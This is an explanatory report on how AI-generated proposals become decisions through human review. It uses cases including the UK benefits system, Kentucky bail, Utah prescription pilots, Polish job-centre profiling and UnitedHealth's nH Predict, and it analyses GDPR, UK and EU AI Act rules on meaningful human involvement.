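# Human review of actions proposed by AI: how proposals become decisions, what care is owed, and how review can be made to work

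## What happens between an AI's proposal and the action?

Organisations use AI systems to recommend specific actions, such as suspending a benefit, rejecting a job applicant, renewing a prescription or running a command on a server. Often the recommendation has no effect until someone or something accepts it. Such a recommendation is a *proposal*, and the person who has to accept, change or refuse it is the *reviewer*. The organisation that uses the system and sets the conditions in which reviewers work is the *deployer*. The company that builds or supplies the system is the *developer*.

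Reviewing proposals is one form of what regulators and researchers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed to reduce a risk. They may check a single output before anyone acts on it, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report, or review many outputs later, as when a developer looks over weeks of results and retrains the system.

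### Five stages

Take a benefits agency that uses an AI system to find people who no longer qualify for a payment. One claimant's case passes through five stages.

1. The system produces an output. It compares the claimant's records with past cases and returns a number: 70% likely to be ineligible.
2. A rule turns the number into a proposal. The agency has chosen a cut-off, and any score at or above it becomes "suspend payment".
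3. The agency's software routes the case to a person or past one.
4. The reviewer reads the file and decides. A decision that departs from the proposal is an *override*, whether the reviewer refuses the suspension outright or changes it to something milder, such as a request for documents.
5. The agency stops the payment or lets it continue, and records what it did.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a process close to this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a machine learning model scores the requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, describes the score as the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee looks at the available information on high-risk requests and approves or declines them. DWP's fairness assessment of the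 tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the median claimant got the money the same day if no fraud control had selected the request, and after one day if the model had selected it and the employee approved it.

DWP never shows the employee the score or tells them that the model made the referral. It also mixes a random sample of low-risk requests into the queue. The model therefore affects only whose request gets a closer look, and the employee receives no proposal to refuse. The imaginary agency's reviewer does receive one, because the file already contains the words "suspend payment" when the reviewer opens it.

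The way requests are routed determines which outcomes a person has to take responsibility for. With Universal Credit advances at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), those are mainly the refusals. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a department spokesperson as saying, "Real people always make the final call". This fits the refusals: over three years, staff turned down about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk. It fits the payments less well, because DWP itself refers to requests that "are approved automatically", and it paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25.

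When an employee refuses a high-risk request, DWP records the referral as correct, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant raises the model's measured accuracy. Hiding the score from the employee reduces this problem because the employee cannot simply defer to it, but the record still measures whether the employee and the model agreed rather than whether the decision was correct.

### From prediction to proposal

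The agency can test the prediction "70% likely to be ineligible" by checking whether about 70 in every 100 claimants with that score turn out to be ineligible. To get from that prediction to "suspend payment", the agency also needs a view about which mistake is worse: cutting off someone who is entitled to the money, or continuing to pay someone who isn't.

Suppose the agency regards a wrongful suspension as four times as bad as a wrongful payment. For a claimant with a 70% probability of being ineligible, suspending has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and paying has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the agency should keep paying. If it regards the two mistakes as equally bad, the expected harms are 0.3 and 0.7, and it should suspend. In general, if a wrongful suspension is *k* times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should suspend once the probability of ineligibility passes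 *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50% when *k* is 1 and 80% when *k* is 4.

Data about claimants can't determine *k*, which is how bad a wrongful suspension is relative to a wrongful payment. But an agency that sets a cut-off has implicitly chosen a value for *k*, even if it has never discussed it. A 70% cut-off only makes sense if a wrongful suspension is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points for the risk of rearrest or of failing to appear in court, and told the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation to release defendants without money bail if their risk was low or moderate, which meant a score below 14. About 90% of defendants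 scored below 14, though judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have kept the existing rate of release, but the legislature chose a higher one because it wanted more people out of jail.

The recommendation also raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cutoff, even after allowing for judges who had ignored the risk levels before the law required them to consider them. Most judges already had the prediction, so new information cannot explain much of the increase. Albright attributes it to judges being partly protected from blame when they follow an official recommendation and the defendant goes on to offend. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they don't measure what judges were afraid of.

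A cut-off can also trigger something much milder than a suspension. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a tool that searches claimants' messages for words and phrases, weights them, and puts an urgent flag on any message that scores above "the chosen threshold". A false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, while a missed message could mean that someone comes to harm. That difference is a good reason to set a low threshold for flagging messages, but not for stopping people's payments.

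### Where the person stands

Deployers arrange human review in four main ways. Asking what happens if the reviewer does nothing helps tell them apart.

**The person decides with advice.** Nothing happens until the person decides, and the proposal is one of several things they consider. In Kentucky, for example, a court officer described the case to the judge over the phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. A judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The person has to form a view of the whole case, which is hard once they have seen a recommendation, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking.

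**The person must approve.** The system prepares the action, which goes ahead only if a person approves it. Utah has been testing this with prescriptions, under a scheme that temporarily relaxes state rules for individual companies. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a system that renews existing prescriptions for common conditions. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The state has since tightened this rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move past this stage, and the office has to agree to the move. About three months after launch, every request still needed a practitioner's authorisation, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI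 Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Approving a proposal is a narrower task than making an open decision. The physician has to judge whether the renewal is acceptable, without working out from scratch what the patient should take. But every case waits for the physician's answer, so a slow reviewer can leave patients without medicine, and approving is the easiest way to clear the queue.

**The action proceeds unless the person objects.** In the next phase of the Utah scheme, the system sends the renewal straight to a pharmacist, who knows that it came from AI and can refer it to a physician at the company. If the pharmacist does nothing unusual, the patient gets the medicine. The pharmacist has to notice, in the middle of other work, that a case deserves a second look. The Utah Office of AI Policy designs its pilots "to change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works", which is considerate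 to pharmacists but makes the check depend on whatever attention they already had to spare.

**The person checks a sample afterwards.** Once the earlier phases end, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires a monthly review of 5–10% of Doctronic's prescription renewals. A newer Utah pilot lets an AI system issue first prescriptions, for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after issue for the next stage of 500, and then reviews a weekly sample. The checker's job is to spot patterns, which is only worth doing if the checker can get the system changed or stopped. Sampling does much less for the individual patient. A 5% sample has a one in twenty chance of including an isolated mistake, and the patient may have finished the treatment before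 anyone reviews it.

Real schemes mix these. In the second phase of Doctronic's pilot, pharmacists could object to renewals, and physicians were also to review every decision for 1,000 patients afterwards. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, objected that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in staged pilots of this kind. The state replies that companies can move to the next stage only if they meet every benchmark. How reassuring this is depends on how well the early reviewers catch mistakes, since their agreement with the system is the main evidence for loosening the checks.

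### Counting catches and false overrides

The benefits agency receives 1,000 proposals a week to suspend a payment. Of these, 50 are wrong because the claimant is entitled to the money, and the other 950 are right. Two numbers describe how the agency's reviewers perform. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals they override. The *false override rate* is the share of right proposals they override.

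Suppose that one week looks like this:

| | Reviewers override | Reviewers accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right proposals | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All proposals | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false override rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. With review, 20 people lose money they were owed instead of 50, but the agency goes on paying 19 people who don't qualify. Total mistakes fall from 50 to 39.

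Right proposals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rise in the false override rate adds many mistakes. If the rate rises from 2% to 4%, the reviewers wrongly reject 38 suspensions a week. Together with the 20 wrongful suspensions they miss, that makes 58 mistakes, more than the 50 the agency would make without reviewers. Whether the review is a failure again depends on *k*. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the weighted total is 50 × 4 = 200 without review and 20 × 4 + 38 = 118 with it, so the review is an improvement by the agency's own standards even though it adds mistakes.

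A single agreement figure shows none of this. Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot, reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. That may well reflect a good system, but a benefits reviewer who approved everything unread would agree with 100% of proposals and be right 95% of the time, yet catch no errors.

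### Fewer mistakes, or someone to answer for them

People who want a human in the process usually argue either that a person will catch errors or that someone should answer for the result. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made an argument about errors when it called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of AI Policy emphasizes accountability when it explains that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover. A patient who is harmed can then complain about a specific person, and the state can act against a licence.

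An arrangement can make a physician answerable for an action without having a physician review it. In Utah the physician may approve a refill directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the second case the prescription has a physician's name on it, but possibly no physician looked at it before it went out. The system may be accurate enough for this to be safe, but then the safety comes from the system and the protocol, while the named physician is answerable for the prescription.

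Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, lists the obstacles they faced: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers who discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser in that position can take the blame for a wrong classification without a fair chance to correct it. Gaube and colleagues describe such people as having "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The EDPS adds that organisations should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for what their systems do.

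Review can also catch most errors but leave responsibility unclear. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread between the two, with neither clearly holding it. If two reviewers checked every file at the benefits agency, they might catch 45 of the 50 wrong suspensions, a far better result than in the week shown in the table. The five people they missed would still want to know which reviewer had agreed to stop their payments and who could restart them.

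## How do organisations turn recommendations into decisions in practice?

Organisations rarely write down how much a recommendation should count. They settle it through working arrangements: the threshold for making a proposal, what happens if nobody acts, the order of the queue, the time allowed for each case, staff targets, who may override a recommendation, and the consequences for anyone who does. Managers often choose these arrangements for other reasons, such as clearing a backlog, and may never ask how they affect a reviewer's willingness to disagree with the system.

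### The weight of ordinary settings

Suppose the benefits agency that receives 1,000 proposals a week has five reviewers, who each work 35 hours. That leaves ten and a half minutes per file. Accepting a proposal takes one click, while overriding it requires a written reason and a manager's signature, which take about 20 minutes in all. A reviewer who overrides ten proposals a week spends more than three hours on paperwork that a colleague who overrides none avoids. If the agency also has a target for completed files, the colleague looks like the better worker.

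The default determines what happens to files that nobody reaches. If the agency suspends payment once a file has waited five days, every unread file becomes a suspension. If it keeps paying until someone decides, the delay favours the claimant. The order of the queue determines which files go unread. If reviewers start with the highest scores and the scores are accurate, the unread files are the borderline ones, where the proposal is most likely to be wrong. Lowering the threshold makes this worse, because it adds borderline files without adding reviewers.

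Reviewers with the authority to override a system may still be afraid to use it because, as the EDPS points out, they could face consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. They also take cues from their employer. The EDPS describes a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when the company had only implied those interests.

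### New information or protection from blame?

Kentucky's 2011 bail law, which added recommendations to the existing risk levels, made judges more lenient near the cut-off. Albright designed her study to test whether the recommendations gave judges new information or changed the consequences they would face for a mistake.

The two explanations predict different results. If only information mattered, decisions should have stayed the same, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If the recommendation protected judges from blame, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation.

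Albright used about 131,000 cases from a period in which the scoring did not change. She subtracted the change in lenient decisions among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants, to remove the effect of anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone. This left a rise of about 50%.

She then looked only at defendants close to the cut-off. Those with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 didn't, though the two groups differ little. Judges also heard "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and the label alone could affect their decisions. So she subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it. This gave a rise of about 40%.

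One complication is that the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in decisions there implied that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the rest gives the final estimate of 30–40%. She also checked defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge would have recognised them as low risk without a label, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

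Albright's explanation is that blame for bail decisions is lopsided. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then offends, but nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail would have been safe to release. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of offending or missing court after release, and counts the resulting blame as a penalty of 4 and keeping the defendant in jail as a penalty of 1. Release has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, so its expected penalty is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the judge sets money bail. If an official recommendation absorbs some of the blame and the 4 falls to 3, the expected penalty for release falls to 0.45. The judge now releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk is still 15%.

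There is strong evidence that recommendations affect decisions apart from the information they carry, but the evidence that concern about blame is the reason is weaker and partly anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a low bail that went against a risk assessment. Some Kentucky judges may instead have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason for departing from them. Either motive would produce much the same figures as concern about blame.

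McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) present a general model of this pressure in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The decision-maker in the model wants the same outcomes as the organisation, but faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake only if it was made by going against the recommendation. The recommendation therefore becomes a default that is risky to depart from.

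The benefits agency in the earlier example treats a wrongful suspension as four times as bad as a wrongful payment, so it should suspend only if the claimant is at least 80% likely to be ineligible. The system proposes a suspension, but the reviewer finds a letter in the file that lowers that probability to 60%. Suspending now has an expected harm of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for paying, so the reviewer should override the proposal.

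Now suppose that a mistaken override also brings the reviewer a penalty of 3, through an audit or a bad appraisal. Paying then has an expected cost of 0.6 × (1 + 3) = 2.4, so the reviewer suspends. The letter doesn't change the decision, even though the reviewer has read it and shares the agency's values. In general, if a wrongful suspension is *k* times as bad as a wrongful payment and the penalty is Δ, the reviewer's threshold for suspending falls from *k*/(*k* + 1) to *k*/(*k* + 1 + Δ), which here is a fall from 80% to 50%.

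McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to reject it, or giving none in uncertain cases so that there is no default to depart from. Withholding a recommendation deprives the reviewer of the information it carried, so it helps only if the reluctance would do more damage than the missing information. They trace the reluctance either to institutions, which may audit or criticise people who depart from recommendations, or to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. A deployer can stop singling out overrides for audit, but it has much less control over loss aversion, and it cannot use their model to find out how reluctant its own reviewers are.

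### Job centres in Poland

The profiling tool in Poland's job centres collected 24 pieces of information about each jobseeker, scored the answers and recommended one of three profiles. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, while people in profile III could get very little help in practice.

The labour ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of jobseekers in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work, so the thresholds mainly divided up a limited budget. The results missed those targets. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, puts the actual shares at 2%, 65% and 33% for profiles I, II and III.

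A clerk made the final decision but had to justify it in writing only when it departed from the recommendation. Staff also had little time. The OECD counted 863 clients for each career counsellor in Polish labour offices in 2014. A counsellor working 1,600 hours a year would have less than two hours per client for all tasks, including profiling.

Clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results, according to early figures in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decisions. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared how their supervisors would react if someone later questioned the decision. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share of corrections below 4%.

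These figures undercount disagreement. Some clerks chose their answers to the questionnaire so that the computer would produce the profile they wanted, which left no override on record. According to HIIG, many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some fitted the profile to what the jobseeker expected. When overriding the computer openly is burdensome, staff who disagree with it may get the result they want without recording an override, and the organisation then cannot learn from their disagreement.

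AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

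### Hiring in the UK

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its findings on automated recruitment tools in 2026. Many of these tools turn a candidate's written answers and test results into a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability. Most employers told the ICO that the scores only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at them on a dashboard and chose candidates themselves.

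The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes instead that, in practice, managers gave their attention to high scorers and often rubber-stamped the rejection of low scorers or never looked at them. In its case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

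Imagine a manager with 300 applications to review in one working day of seven and a half hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the 40 green candidates at the top of the queue takes 400 minutes and leaves 50 for the other 260 people, or less than 12 seconds each. The manager has full authority to rescue a red candidate and isn't afraid to use it, but the order of the queue and the shortage of time are enough to turn the recommendations into decisions. Whoever wrote the training probably did want every candidate reviewed, but the workload set for the manager made that impossible.

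The ICO told employers either to give every candidate a real review or to accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards the law then requires. Some employers have already dropped even token review of rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they had automated rejections entirely.

### Health insurance in the United States

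The largest dispute about software's role in refusals of care concerns nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million other patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage, a form of Medicare that private insurers run.

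The lawsuit is about who decided when the care would stop. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that the company used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) expressly leaves that question for later.

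Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes a target reportedly found in naviHealth's internal documents. In 2023 staff were supposed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day prediction, and they risked discipline if they missed the target. If the report is accurate, the software's estimate would have determined most refusals even if a physician had signed every one. No court has made a finding about this.

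The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 patients. The error rate among those patients could be much lower, because people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. It could also be high, since sick and elderly patients may have good cases but no energy to pursue them.

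The Minnesota court cites stronger evidence of a change in outcomes, a 2024 report by US Senate staff which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in the company and the tool together, so this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of new managers, policies or targets.

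The judge has since dismissed several state-law claims because federal law takes precedence, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept its written promises about who would make coverage decisions, and it doesn't have to settle whether nH Predict is accurate.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and about how the company evaluated and paid staff who made recommendations on care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The order includes records from before the company introduced nH Predict, because changes in training and incentives could show how the company used it.

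No court has yet ruled on the main allegations. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Magistrate judge Elkins’s *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

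Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar lawsuit. In another, against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a different system, PxDx, let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, Cigna's doctors were formally deciding claims they could not have read.

### Debt notices in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2019. It looked for welfare overpayments to recover by comparing the income that recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with the tax office's records. When the two records differ, someone still has to find out which is wrong, or whether they cover different periods, before concluding that there was an overpayment.

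According to the EDPS, mismatches often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

The EDPS says that Robodebt staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so. But management rewarded the volume of notices, and the EDPS concludes that the result was "widespread injustice". More training would have done little for these staff as long as that incentive remained, though it might have helped Polish clerks, who had too little of it.

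### The case for standardising

Organisations have good reason to want staff to follow a common recommendation. Before Poland introduced profiling, about 90% of jobseekers belonged to a priority group, but in 2011 fewer than 13% got a place on an employment programme. Because the rules gave priority to almost everyone, clerks had to decide who got a place. Two people with the same needs could get different answers in different towns, and neither could easily find out why. A shared scoring rule could make those choices more consistent.

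Speed matters to the people waiting as well as to the organisation. The ICO accepts that recruitment tools make hiring faster and more efficient, and a rejected candidate may prefer an answer this week to a careful one in two months. Algorithms may also improve decisions. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% without raising crime. But that estimate compares judges with an algorithm acting alone, so it does not show what will happen when judges see the algorithm's advice and can reject it.

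That freedom can let prejudice back in. Albright points to research in which decision-makers responded differently to an algorithm depending on the age or social status of the person whose case they were deciding. An organisation might reasonably make overrides harder for this reason, but doing so also obstructs a reviewer who has a letter showing that the claimant is entitled to the money. Asking for a short reason for every decision, including acceptances, would at least avoid putting the whole burden on reviewers who disagree with the recommendation.

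A common rule can also spread a prejudice that would otherwise have stayed in one office. Poland's scoring rules assessed women differently from men in every job centre that used them. But the rules were easier to challenge than the private habits of clerks in almost 350 towns and cities. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules after going to court, and published them.

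## When does the law treat a decision as made by a person?

An employer has extra legal duties when software, rather than a manager, rejects a candidate. In the EU, the employer needs a specific legal ground for letting the software decide. In both the EU and the UK, it must tell candidates about the automated decision and let them ask for a person to step in. These duties apply to a *solely automated decision*, which is one made without meaningful human involvement.

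Deployers therefore have a reason to put a person in the process even if that person doesn't improve the decisions. Suppose the benefits agency pays a clerk to approve 1,000 suspensions a week at ten seconds each. If clicking "approve" were enough to make the decisions human, less than three hours of work a week would free the agency from all the extra duties. Legislators, courts and regulators have had to work out what else the person must contribute, and their answers differ.

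### The EU rule and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to a decision about a person that is based "solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

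An organisation may take such a decision only if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. It must also offer safeguards, including the chance to obtain human intervention, give a point of view and challenge the decision. People also have a right to information about the logic involved. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it amounts to a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has complained.

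The same judgment, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, dealt with an obvious way round the prohibition. A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

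If the court had accepted this, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have given one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be the decision. SCHUFA produced the score by *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score still counts as the decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

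The judgment doesn't specify how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but a high agreement rate may mean that the scores are usually right. A court would need to know what the recipient did when the file and the score supported different decisions.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection when two companies split these steps, and that gap is smaller if the person being scored can get both the score and the explanation from the same organisation. That organisation would still have to show that its own decision involved a human.

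The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when its changes to the EU's AI rules took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The UK rule since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

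- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.
- **Article 22B** keeps strict limits on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It also rules them out where the organisation relies on one particular legal basis, a list of public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.
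- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for significant decisions. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- **Article 22D** lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of case involve a person meaningfully.

An ordinary UK employer can therefore let software reject candidates without their consent if it has a lawful basis, stays within the limits on sensitive data and offers the safeguards. It still has to be honest about whether a person or the software is making the decision.

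The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass that test if an intelligence officer could have opened the file, even if the officer never did. An employer's decision made in the same way would fail the test in Article 22A, which requires human involvement in the decision rather than just the opportunity for it.

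Parliament left "meaningful" undefined, and the ICO has proposed criteria. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- know enough, through training and qualifications, to judge how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong; and
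- weigh the information that the decision relied on.

This has to happen for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. If a benefits agency reviewed a random 10% of its 1,000 weekly proposals, at most 100 of the resulting decisions could count as made by a person, however well the checkers did their work.

The involvement must also come before the decision takes effect. The people who designed the system don't count, because they finished their work long before the case arose, and neither does anyone who only types in the data. If a bank reviews a credit limit only after the customer has challenged it, the review is a safeguard for an automated decision and does not make the original decision human. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data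 before deciding to issue a warning.

The ICO also tells organisations to take particular care with profiling, because reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge a complicated profile. The manager in the clocking-in example can easily check a list of arrival times, but she would find it much harder to check a score that predicted which employees would become unreliable.

The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to use it as the basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The criteria are therefore the regulator's provisional reading of the law, and a court could disagree. The ICO says, though, that its guidance under the previous Article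 22 already required more than a rubber stamp.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, a deployer can avoid the rules on automated decisions by showing that a person decided. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, instead assigns a system to a risk category based on what it is for, and applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services, as well as use as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

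In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission takes the view that adding a reviewer does not change a system's category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. Human oversight is one of the legal requirements for a high-risk system.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, these requirements begin with the developer, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both (paragraph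 3).

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to people who take decisions;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
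- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Point (b) is unusual for legislation in naming a psychological tendency, but it requires little. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong recommendation at the end of a long day. The developer can explain the problem in a manual or put a warning on the screen, but does not control the deployer's staffing or targets. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

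Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which removes the protection in some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

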